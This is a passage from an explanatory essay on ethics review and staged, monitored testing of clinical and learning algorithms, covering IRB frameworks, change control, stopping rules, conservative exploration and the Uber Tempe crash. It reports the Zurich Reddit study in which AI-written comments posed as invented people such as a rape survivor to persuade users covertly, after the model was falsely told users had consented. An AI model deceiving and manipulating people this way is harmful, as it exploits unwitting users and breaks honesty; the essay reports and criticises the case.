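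The advice had no legal force, and HHS's *SACHRP Committee* records that the committee ended on 31 March 2025. The advice dealt mainly with the people whose data train an algorithm and gave boards little help in deciding when an algorithm is ready to act on someone.

### Reviewing one stage at a time

Tamiko Eto, a specialist in research compliance, and several colleagues have proposed that boards review a project in stages as it gets closer to affecting people, and published an early version of the proposal in 2024. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper, asks researchers to begin by stating what the system does, for whom, in what setting, and which decisions people may not base on it. Its example is a program that outlines tumours on scans for surgeons planning operations on adults. The program may not be used in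 emergencies or on children, and the surgeon makes the final decision.

This statement specifies the people and conditions for a safety claim, but not the version of the algorithm, the harm or how often it occurs. A board would have to ask for those separately.

The MRCT Center, a research policy centre linked to Harvard, worked with the review company WCG on its framework, which starts with seven questions for the board:

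1. Is the project research?
2. Does it involve human participants?
3. Is the AI the treatment being studied, or only a tool for running the study?
4. Where did the algorithm come from, and what is its intended use?
5. Has anyone analysed its risks?
6. Is the study exempt?
7. Is the risk more than minimal?

If the protocol doesn't describe the algorithm's stage of development, intended use and validation, the board asks for those details before continuing its review. The framework then lists questions for each of its three stages, discovery, translation and deployment.

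The University of Washington turned these ideas into a procedure in August 2025, for studies led by its medical school that use its patients or their data. Its board reviews one stage at a time, and researchers must submit a new application or a modification, with an updated form about the AI, before moving to the next. Discovery and translation studies usually qualify for expedited review, while deployment studies are more likely to go to the full board. The university also widened its reading of "human subject" to cover some work on data without identifiers, because someone could re-identify the people.

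Together, the three frameworks suggest the following evidence:

| Stage | Use of the algorithm | What the board should see before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | It learns from data, and nobody relies on its outputs | The source of the data and permission to use them; whether they represent the intended patients; a defined task that the algorithm can do on past data; early error rates |
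| Translation | People check its outputs but don't act on them | Results in varied groups; tests with ambiguous and hostile inputs; usability tests with the intended staff; a risk assessment with safeguards; a record of versions |
| Deployment | Its outputs influence real decisions | Before ordinary use: results on safety and benefit, broken down by group; staff training; plans for monitoring and for reporting incidents |

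A deployment study also needs safeguards from its first day. Eto and colleagues want staff and participants to be able to override the algorithm, and participants to know that AI is involved. They also want plans for monitoring the algorithm and for switching it off safely.

The requirement to apply again is probably the most useful part of this approach because it creates a boundary that the technology lacks. The sepsis team, for example, would have to return to the board before changing that display setting. The limits on researchers' claims are useful too. Eto and colleagues say that after discovery, researchers shouldn't describe a tool as useful in the real world, because it has only found patterns in old data. The AI Clinician's published claim to choose better treatments than doctors would not have met this standard.

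The lists specify which documents a board should receive, but not how good the results must be. Two boards could follow the framework correctly and still reach opposite decisions on the same validation report, such as one showing a 3% rate of dangerous recommendations. Some vagueness is unavoidable, because a rate that is acceptable for a brushing app could be far too high for a sedation controller. But a board could require researchers to name the harm and an acceptable rate before seeing the results.

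The definition of the translation stage is also slightly unclear about silent trials. Eto and colleagues allow testing alongside normal care, but describe the stage as separate from live patient data and hospital record systems. A board that took this separation literally would rule out silent trials on live data, like the one in which the Toronto team discovered that its kidney model failed on a new image format. Washington's rule is clearer because it only forbids translation studies from affecting care.

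The deployment stage covers everything from the first patient to a trial with thousands. Eto and colleagues note that it often starts with small studies, but they don't set separate evidence requirements for small and large ones.

*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls review in three stages "an emerging gold standard". Agreement between institutions is weaker support than it looks because their versions are not independent. Eto and a co-author sat on the task force behind the MRCT framework, which cites their earlier paper, and Washington based its guidance largely on both. Several groups found the idea sensible, but none has shown that it protects participants better.

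### When the treatment changes after approval

Under the Common Rule, researchers must get the board's approval before changing an approved study, unless the change is needed to remove an immediate hazard. This is simple to apply to a locked algorithm, because any new version is a change, but an adaptive algorithm changes as part of the plan. Oralytics, for example, updated its policy every week for about ten months, or more than 40 times. If its board had needed two weeks to approve each new policy, the algorithm would have fallen further behind schedule with every update.

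Researchers can instead treat the learning rule as the intervention, roughly as the Oralytics team did. The board then approves the rule and its limits, and updates within those limits are part of the approved study.

The FDA does something similar for devices on the market through predetermined change control plans, which let manufacturers make changes that the agency has reviewed in advance. In the plan, the manufacturer describes how it will collect data, retrain the algorithm, and test and release each version, and assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. It can release a version only if that version keeps the device's intended use and passes its tests.

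| | Approve each change | Approve limits in advance |
|---|---|---|
| What the board examines | Each new version and its test results | The learning rule, its limits and the tests each version must pass |
| Effect on learning | Updates wait for the board | Updates can happen on schedule |
| Main danger | Reviewers get used to approving changes without much thought | Something harmful happens within the limits |
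| Best suited to | Rare, large changes | Frequent, small changes |

Advance approval is reasonable if the board would accept the worst policy that the limits allow. In the 2022 design for Oralytics, the chance of sending a prompt could never exceed 75%. Over 140 decisions, a policy always at that limit would send an average of 105 prompts. A board can decide whether 105 possibly useless dental-care prompts are acceptable without seeing every policy the algorithm might learn. Limits for an insulin controller are much harder to set because they would have to rule out a dangerous dose for each patient at each moment, and a dose that is right after a meal can be deadly before one.

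The tests in a plan can also miss harm that builds up gradually. Suppose a controller harms 2% of patients, and each new version passes if its rate of harm is at most 0.2 percentage points higher than the previous version's. After 20 updates the rate could reach 6%, even though every version passed. Comparing every version with the one the board originally approved would prevent this.

Repeated testing creates another problem. If a test wrongly passes a harmful version with probability p, and the algorithm produces k harmful versions whose test results are independent, then

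chance that at least one gets through = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 5% and k = 20, this is 64%, so a test that looks strict for one update can give weak protection over a whole trial.

The frameworks leave most of these details to the board. The MRCT Center recommends asking whether there are limits on how far an algorithm can adapt, and agreeing in advance on what would trigger another review or a return to an earlier version. Eto and colleagues want the monitoring plan to specify which measures the team will track, how often, who will check them, and what results would lead the team to change or stop the study. Washington adds that researchers should state in consent forms whether the system is adaptive, and consider asking for consent again if the risks change.

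A change control plan also starts with more evidence than a first trial does. The FDA has already judged the original version safe and effective enough to sell, so it has to decide how far later versions may differ from that one. Before a first trial, no version has been tested in people. A board that copies the FDA's method should therefore set much tighter limits at the start and widen them only as evidence arrives.

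### How well boards do this work

A US board needs at least five members, including one scientist, one non-scientist and one person from outside the institution. The rule requires enough expertise to review the board's usual work, but not specifically a statistician or anyone who understands software. Boards can invite outside experts, who can't vote. Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed* reports a suggestion that boards recruit computer scientists from their own campuses. Washington generally consults AI specialists for translation and deployment studies.

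The best evidence on the consistency of ethics review predates the current wave of AI. Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) submitted one low-risk study, designed to qualify for expedited review, to 43 clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They described the results in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*.

| Decision | Sites |
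|---|---|
| Exempt from review | 1 |
| Expedited review | 10 |
| Full board review | 31 |
| Rejected as too risky | 1 |

For one multisite observational study, which most boards should have found easy to review, approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. Three-quarters of the sites asked for at least one resubmission, mostly to change the wording of the consent form. Twelve sites asked for changes that would have *increased* the risk to participants, and two insisted on them. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test with a learning algorithm, but boards seem unlikely to agree more about something less familiar.

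Boards have disagreed about dangerous studies too. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, revealed that it had invented a surgical gel and submitted a fake trial of it to three commercial boards. Two rejected the trial, but the third approved it.

Institutions differ on which AI studies need ethics review. Marymount University's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* requires review of all AI research, whether or not it involves people. At other institutions, a project that uses data without identifiers may not need review. *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research* (Huang, 2026), a presentation by a member of Emory University's review board, describes institutions' approaches as still evolving.

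Nobody has shown that the new frameworks improve decisions. Eto and colleagues criticise a pilot at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which added questions about AI to the review process, because it measured reviewers' attitudes and not whether their decisions changed or participants were safer. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to their own framework. They refined it through presentations at more than 28 institutions and conferences, using invented cases, and report that at least 21 institutions have adopted or adapted it. Eto says in *AI HSR Risk Reference Tool* that a companion guide raised reviewers' confidence by 21%, which helps only if the reviewers are right. A better test would be to give boards protocols with known faults, such as a simulator tested on its own training data, and count how many faults they find with and without the framework.

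### Is review worth the burden?

Some critics, such as the law professor Carl Schneider in *The Censor's Hand* (2015), think boards do more harm than good. They argue that delays and paperwork do a lot of uncounted damage, while there is hardly any evidence that boards prevent injuries. Their favourite example is a checklist that only reminded doctors to do things like wash their hands when inserting catheters. It helped to cut bloodstream infections in Michigan's ICUs by up to two-thirds. In 2007 federal officials objected that the project had needed a fuller ethics review, and data collection stopped for a time.

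Critics are right that there is little evidence on whether ethics boards protect people. Federal agencies had not yet worked out how to measure this, and GAO's 2023 report *Institutional Review Boards* recommended that they examine how to do so. The TGN1412 trial also shows that a board can ask sensible questions and still miss the most important one.

But the injuries that boards prevent are difficult to count. A researcher who expects a board to ask about emergency care may arrange it before applying, and no record will show the board's influence. Much of the delay in the 43-site study came from repeated reviews of the same protocol and edits to forms. Reformers can cut both without giving up independent review. Since 2020, the Common Rule has generally required US institutions that collaborate on a study to rely on a single board.

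Exempting more data work on learning algorithms from review could be reasonable if boards spent the time they saved on studies in which an algorithm is first used with patients. Current policy may bring the exemptions without the added attention to those studies. HHS is considering a revision of the Common Rule that would expand exemptions and reduce the burden on researchers and boards. COGR, an association of more than 230 research universities and related institutions, has also asked for simpler rules. Boards would have fewer studies to review, but they would also have less help with difficult ones because the federal office that oversees them has shrunk. It has about 10 people, when full staffing would be about 40, according to the consumer group Public Citizen.

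### Experiments outside the system

Many experiments with algorithms never reach a board. For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds. An algorithm already chose which of their friends' posts to show. Researchers held back a share of the posts containing positive words for some users, and a share of those containing negative words for others. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote, and slightly more negative ones.

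"Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks" (2014) relied on users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. Nobody had asked them to consent to the experiment itself. As a private company, Facebook had no duty to follow the Common Rule, the US federal policy on research with human subjects. Cornell University's ethics board decided that it didn't need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment and co-author Jeffrey Hancock, who worked at Cornell, had seen only the results. The journal later published a statement of concern about the lack of consent.

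A board might well have approved the study, perhaps on condition that Facebook told participants about it afterwards. The average effect was tiny, but an average can't show whether a few vulnerable people reacted badly. If 1 user in 10,000 had, that would have been about 69 people. A board could have asked whether to leave out teenagers, or how anyone would notice a user in distress.

Companies often run experiments like this to improve their products. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid revealed that it had told some poorly matched pairs of users that they were excellent matches, to see whether the claim itself would make them talk. OpenAI's live comparison of GPT-4o versions is another example. Such tests usually have no federal funding, and a company can say it wants a better product rather than general knowledge. The FDA's rules apply if the product is a medical device, but a general chatbot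 may not be one, even if people ask it about their headaches.

There is a decent argument against restricting product tests. A company can legally give an untested change to everybody, which exposes more people and teaches the company less than trying the change on half of them. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer et al., 2019) found that people often disapprove of comparing two options in an experiment even when they would accept giving either one to everyone. Restricting only the experiments could push companies to make changes without testing them. But the argument is strongest when both options are harmless, and it doesn't justify deliberately giving users something that the company expects to make them feel worse.

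A study can go ahead with serious problems even after an ethics committee reviews it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and its members didn't know they were in an experiment. Some comments were written as if by invented people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some replies, the researchers first used another language model to guess the user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. The team reported in a draft that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones.

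A faculty ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024 and called the study exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding, and persuasion research falls outside the Human Research Act. According to the forum's moderators, the team switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without going back to the committee. This changed the intervention itself and made the study more intrusive.

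The researchers said they checked each comment for harm before posting it, and that asking for consent would have made the experiment unrealistic. Both points have some force, since people argue differently when they know they are talking to a machine. But the team could have recruited volunteers who agreed in advance to some deception, as the US exemption for benign interventions requires. The team also falsely told the language model that the users had given informed consent.

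The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

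## Designing the first exposure of people

Because most algorithms have no dose to reduce, a team has to limit the first exposure of people in other ways. It can start low on each of the following and raise them as evidence comes in:

- **The range of permitted actions.** A sedation controller might begin with a low cap on how fast it can infuse propofol.
- **Autonomy.** The controller can suggest doses before it runs the pump.
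- **The number and frailty of the people.** The team can treat one healthy adult a day, then several, and only later people with heart or lung disease.
- **Duration.** A 20-minute colonoscopy can come before a three-hour operation.
- **Freedom to learn.** The team can lock the controller at first, then allow updates between groups of patients.

Raising one of these limits at a time is safer. Suppose a team gives the controller full control of the pump in the same week that it admits its first frail patients. If oxygen drops then become more common, nobody can tell which change caused the increase. A team can also lower one limit while it raises another, for example by going back to healthy patients whenever it gives the controller more autonomy.

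Limits on the controller can also cause harm, so they should never block the action that makes the patient safe. For example, a cap on the infusion rate helps only if the controller can still stop the pump immediately.

### What it means to see no harm

How quickly a team can raise these limits depends on what it can conclude from patients who come to no harm. Suppose each patient has the same chance p of being harmed, and that one patient's result doesn't affect another's. The chance of seeing no harm in n patients is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

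p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Patients, none harmed | Upper bound, exact | Upper bound, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If a controller harms none of 20 patients, its true harm rate could still be as high as one in seven. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, a team needs about 3,000 patients, none of whom are harmed. In a trial of 300 patients, the upper bound on the harm rate is 1% if no one is harmed and about 1.6% if one patient is.

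The safety claim for the invented propofol controller was that fewer than 5 in 100 patients would have a serious oxygen drop. A trial of 59 patients with no drops would support that claim, but a good controller with a true rate of 2% would pass only about 30% of the time. A larger trial can reduce the risk that a good controller fails by chance. A trial of 181 patients that allows up to four drops gives the same confidence, and the same controller would pass it about 70% of the time.

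In these formulas, n is the number of patients, not decisions. If the controller makes 50 decisions for each of 20 patients, n is 20, not 1,000, because a patient who tolerates the first dose well will probably tolerate the next one too.

### A staged plan for the sedation controller

The plan below takes version 2.1 of the controller from a room with no patients to ordinary use in several hospitals. The numbers are illustrative. The controller has already passed a silent trial, and it stays locked throughout.

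| Step | Who takes part | What the controller may do | When the team stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | 20 crews of staff, no patients | Sedate a simulated patient | A crew takes more than 30 seconds to react to a planted fault |
| Advice | 20 healthy adults, one hospital | Suggest a dose, which an anaesthetist must accept | One patient needs help breathing after an accepted dose, or anaesthetists reject more than 1 suggestion in 20 as too high |
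| Supervised control | 20 healthy adults, one hospital | Run the pump under a cap, with an anaesthetist in the room | The third oxygen drop, or one patient who needs help breathing |
| Wider use | 181 healthy or mildly ill adults, several hospitals | Run the pump, with a nurse watching and an anaesthetist within call | The fifth oxygen drop, or one patient with lasting harm |

The rehearsal uses real staff and a simulated patient. O'Driscoll, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence generation for digital health technologies*, call this clinical simulation and describe a small example. Ten clinicians each matched ten invented cancer patients to clinical trials, using a new program for five and searching the usual databases for the other five. With the program they worked faster, found more relevant trials and needed less mental effort. Roche makes the program and funded the report. The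 exercise measured how well people did when the software worked, but a sedation rehearsal should concentrate on what they do when it fails. The team can let a sensor slip off, or have the controller order far too much propofol, and time how long the staff take to notice.

Patients are first exposed to the controller in the advice step, when it suggests a dose once a minute and the pump does nothing until the anaesthetist accepts. The team would wait between the first few patients, as drug trials have done since TGN1412. The rule about rejected suggestions can end the trial before anyone gets hurt, but it may fail if a busy anaesthetist starts accepting every suggestion out of habit. The team could check for this by occasionally displaying an absurd dose that the pump will not deliver and counting how often somebody accepts it.

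In the supervised step, the anaesthetist's only job is to watch the controller and take over when necessary. The team should count every takeover meant to prevent an oxygen drop as a drop, because otherwise a quick anaesthetist will make a dangerous controller look safe.

A stopping rule can also make mistakes, and the team can calculate how often before the trial starts. These are the chances that the rule of three drops in 20 patients would stop the trial, compared with a stricter rule of two:

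| True rate of oxygen drops | Stop at the third drop | Stop at the second drop |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 6% |
| 5% | 8% | 26% |
| 15% | 60% | 82% |
| 30% | 96% | 99% |

Stopping at the third drop will catch a terrible controller, but it lets through four in ten controllers that are three times worse than the claim allows. The stricter rule catches more of these but also stops more good controllers. It may still be the better choice for a first trial, because a false alarm delays the developers by some weeks, while missing a bad controller harms patients.

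Only the final step tests the safety claim as written, because the claim applies to use with a nurse watching and an anaesthetist within call. If the true rate of drops were 15%, the fifth would come after about 33 patients on average, so the trial would end long before it reached 181. Frailer patients come later and need a separate claim and a separate test. After that, thousands of patients need to be monitored for rarer harms, such as deaths.

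If a rule stops the trial and the team changes the controller, the new version goes back at least one step and its count restarts at zero. Teams will find this frustrating, so they should write the rule down before the trial starts.

### Why learning breaks the calculation

The rule of three assumes that every patient faces the same risk. If the controller updates after every 20 patients, a trial of 300 people without any harm still gives an upper bound of 1% on the harm rate, but only for the average across 15 versions. The latest version has treated only 20 people, so its bound is 14%. If the first 14 versions were harmless and the last one harmed 10% of patients, there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing no harm in the trial.

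The calculation also assumes that patients' results are independent, but shared learning links them. If the first 20 patients happen to tolerate large doses, the controller may raise the dose for all of the hundreds who follow.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that early data push the controller towards a policy that harms one patient in five, and that otherwise it harms nobody. A patient's average risk is then 2%. If harms were independent, a trial of 300 patients would have about a 0.2% chance of seeing none, but with this controller the chance is about 90%. A trial with no harms would show that learning went well this time. It would give little idea of what would happen if another hospital started the same algorithm from scratch, because the whole trial is only one run of the learning process.

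The simplest approach is to lock the controller while the team tests a claim and let it learn between tests. A change control plan can set limits on the updates in advance, but each substantial update still needs to be tested on its own group of closely monitored patients.

### Conservative exploration

A team that wants the controller to learn while it treats patients can at least limit what the learning costs. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, worked out a method for bandit problems, a simple kind of reinforcement learning in which a program repeatedly picks one of several actions and collects a reward. Their example is a company that wants to try new web pages but can't afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any time. One action is the default, such as the current page or, in medicine, standard care. After every decision t, the learner must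 satisfy

total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − a) × μ₀ × t

where μ₀ is the average reward of the default action and a is the share that the learner may give up.

Suppose standard sedation earns 0.8 per decision, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a is 0.1. Over 50 decisions, standard care would earn 40, so the floor is 0.9 × 0.8 × 50 = 36. If the team has to assume that an experiment might earn nothing, the learner can run at most five, because the other 45 decisions, using standard sedation, earn exactly 36.

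The floor applies from the first decision, so the learner has to build up a budget before it can experiment. Each standard dose earns 0.8 while the floor rises by only 0.72, which adds 0.08 to the budget. An experiment might earn nothing and use up 0.72, so the learner needs nine standard doses first. The algorithm of Wu and colleagues picks the most promising action, but uses the default instead if a pessimistic estimate shows that the action could take the budget below zero. The default is a fallback, as random prompts were in Oralytics. Once the data show that a new action is reasonably good, the pessimistic estimate improves and the learner can try that action more often.

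The guarantee covers expected rewards and holds with a high probability that the designers choose. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) tightens it by applying the floor to the rewards that the learner actually receives.

*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies it to each decision separately, so in the example above no action may have an expected reward below 0.72.

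Sedation is harder than a bandit problem because each dose changes how the patient will respond to the next. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends conservative exploration to such problems. It also points out that nobody can guarantee a learner will never do worse than the baseline.

A floor on total reward doesn't protect each person. If the 50 decisions concern 50 different patients, the last five could stop breathing, each with a reward of zero, while good results in the first 45 keep the total at 36. That trade-off is acceptable for web pages, where a sale to one visitor makes up for a sale lost to another, but a good result in one patient doesn't make up for harm to another.

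Even the floor on each decision applies only to the average reward across patients. A dose with a reward of 0.9 for 85% of patients and zero for the other 15% has an expected reward of 0.765, which is above the floor of 0.72. Conservative exploration can keep a trial from doing badly overall, but each patient also needs limits that apply regardless of the exploration budget, such as a maximum dose and an automatic stop when oxygen falls.

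### Reporting and independent monitoring

DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline, covers small early studies in which an AI system's advice affects the care of real patients. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones, which experts chose in two survey rounds, each with more than 120 participants.

For the sedation trial, researchers would report the exact version of the controller, how it handled missing data, how they trained the staff, and how often and why anaesthetists departed from the controller's advice. They would also list errors and harms, including indirect ones, and give the date, reason and results of every change to the system. The guideline treats clinicians as participants as well as patients, because the clinicians' experience affects how well the system works.

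A complete report can still describe a bad study, and the guideline's developers warn against treating completeness as a mark of quality. They wrote the guideline for systems that support clinicians, so it fits the advice step better than the steps in which the controller runs the pump. They left out users' trust in the system because researchers have no agreed way to measure it. This omission matters because a supervisor who trusts the controller too much can miss its mistakes.

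Published reports come too late to protect the people in the trial, so an independent data monitoring committee examines the data while the trial is running and can recommend stopping it. The committee is usually made up of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the result. Its independence matters because developers who have spent years on a controller will be tempted to explain away a third drop in oxygen levels.

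An adaptive algorithm makes the committee's job harder because the committee needs results for each version, and at 20 patients a week the controller would produce a new version every week. Automatic pauses therefore have to stop the trial when a problem is urgent, and the committee can then decide whether it should restart. Frequent checks also cause more false alarms. When data accumulate between looks, five looks that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm raise the overall chance to about 14%, which seems acceptable in a first trial.

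Monitoring has to continue after the trial. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, distinguish between tracking a model's technical performance, tracking whether its benefit to patients seems to last, and running trials that can show cause and effect. They propose deciding in advance which warning signs should trigger a new trial. Otherwise, a hospital could watch a slow decline for years without testing whether the system still helps.

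### When the supervisor stops watching

Most of the staged plan relies on a person to catch the controller's mistakes. If the controller makes a dangerous error in a share e of patients, and the supervisor misses a share m of those errors, then

harm rate = e × m

With e and m both at 10%, the harm rate is 1%. Suppose the developers improve the controller until e is 2%. If the supervisor relaxes and misses half the errors, the harm rate is still 1%.

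A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 shows how this can happen. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described it in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). A Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed.

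The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, only as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't predict where she was going. Its designers had also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they occasionally met pedestrians crossing mid-block.

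The system detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking very hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms and to give the operator time to act. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the crash completely, not if it could only soften the impact. This limit ruled out hard braking that might have helped.

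The operator was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show. She had looked towards it for nearly a third of the trip. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's safety culture. The company had weakened several other protections, each for a practical reason:

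- It switched off Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid interference between radars. Volvo's simulations suggested that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.
- About five months before the crash, it went from two operators per car to one, which allowed it to test more cars.
- It had cameras pointed at the operators but rarely reviewed the video. Even so, it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year.

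Blaming only the remaining operator would overlook that each of these changes made her more important without making her more likely to pay attention.

People are very poor at monitoring a machine that seldom fails, and the rarer the failures, the less well they detect them. Investigators call this automation complacency and cite research that found it in air traffic control, aviation crashes, simulated industrial monitoring and the grounding of a passenger ship. As an algorithm improves, the human supervision meant to keep its trial safe can therefore become less effective.

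An anaesthetist has some advantages over a test driver, because an alarm sounds when oxygen falls and there is usually more than a second to act. But a controller that has behaved well for 200 patients can lead to the same inattention, so the team needs to test the supervisor as well as the controller. One way is to plant absurd doses. Uber's changes after the crash suggest other measures. The company brought back the second operator, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera that sounds a chime and alerts a manager when the operator looks away for several seconds. The NTSB concluded that such measures begin to address the problem, but nobody had yet shown how much they helped.

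Supervision can also fail when too many people need the supervisor at once. One anaesthetist covering six rooms can deal with an emergency in one of them, but if all six controllers run the same faulty update, several emergencies may start together.

### Bystanders and the rules for road tests

The woman who died in Tempe had not agreed to take part in a test. Unlike a hospital, which can ask each patient for consent, a car company can't ask everyone who might cross the street, so public authorities have to decide for them whether a test is acceptable. Arizona had no application process for tests with an operator in the car, so Uber submitted nothing to the state's transport department before or during its tests.

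California now requires something close to a staged plan for autonomous vehicles. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the rules, which the department adopted in April. A manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to offer a commercial service. Each test phase requires 50,000 miles for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy trucks, and the manufacturer must also prepare a safety case. The department can limit a company's fleet size and restrict where, how fast and in what weather its vehicles may drive.

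The mileage requirement can reveal only frequent failures. By the rule of three, a car that drives 50,000 miles without injuring anyone might still injure someone about every 17,000 miles. To show that its cars' death rate is below 1 per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for American drivers, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that no other state requires a specific number of test miles. The requirement is still a useful filter, but the power to limit fleets and conditions probably protects bystanders more, because it reduces the damage from failures that the test miles didn't reveal.

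The United States still has no federal tests of how well automated cars drive. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration plans to define the skills an automated vehicle needs and ways to measure them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). It will begin by asking for public comment and hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends. The plan follows failures by cars already in commercial service. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its motorway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses.

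In September 2026 the US Department of Transportation promised the first safety standards for automated vehicles' competence, along with fewer regulatory barriers (*Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*). The SELF-DRIVE Act, which was pending in Congress in May, would stop states from restricting the introduction of an automated driving system once its manufacturer has developed a safety case, according to Sidley. If the bill became law before the federal tests were ready, California might no longer be able to insist on its steps, and the manufacturer's own safety case could be the main evidence of safety.
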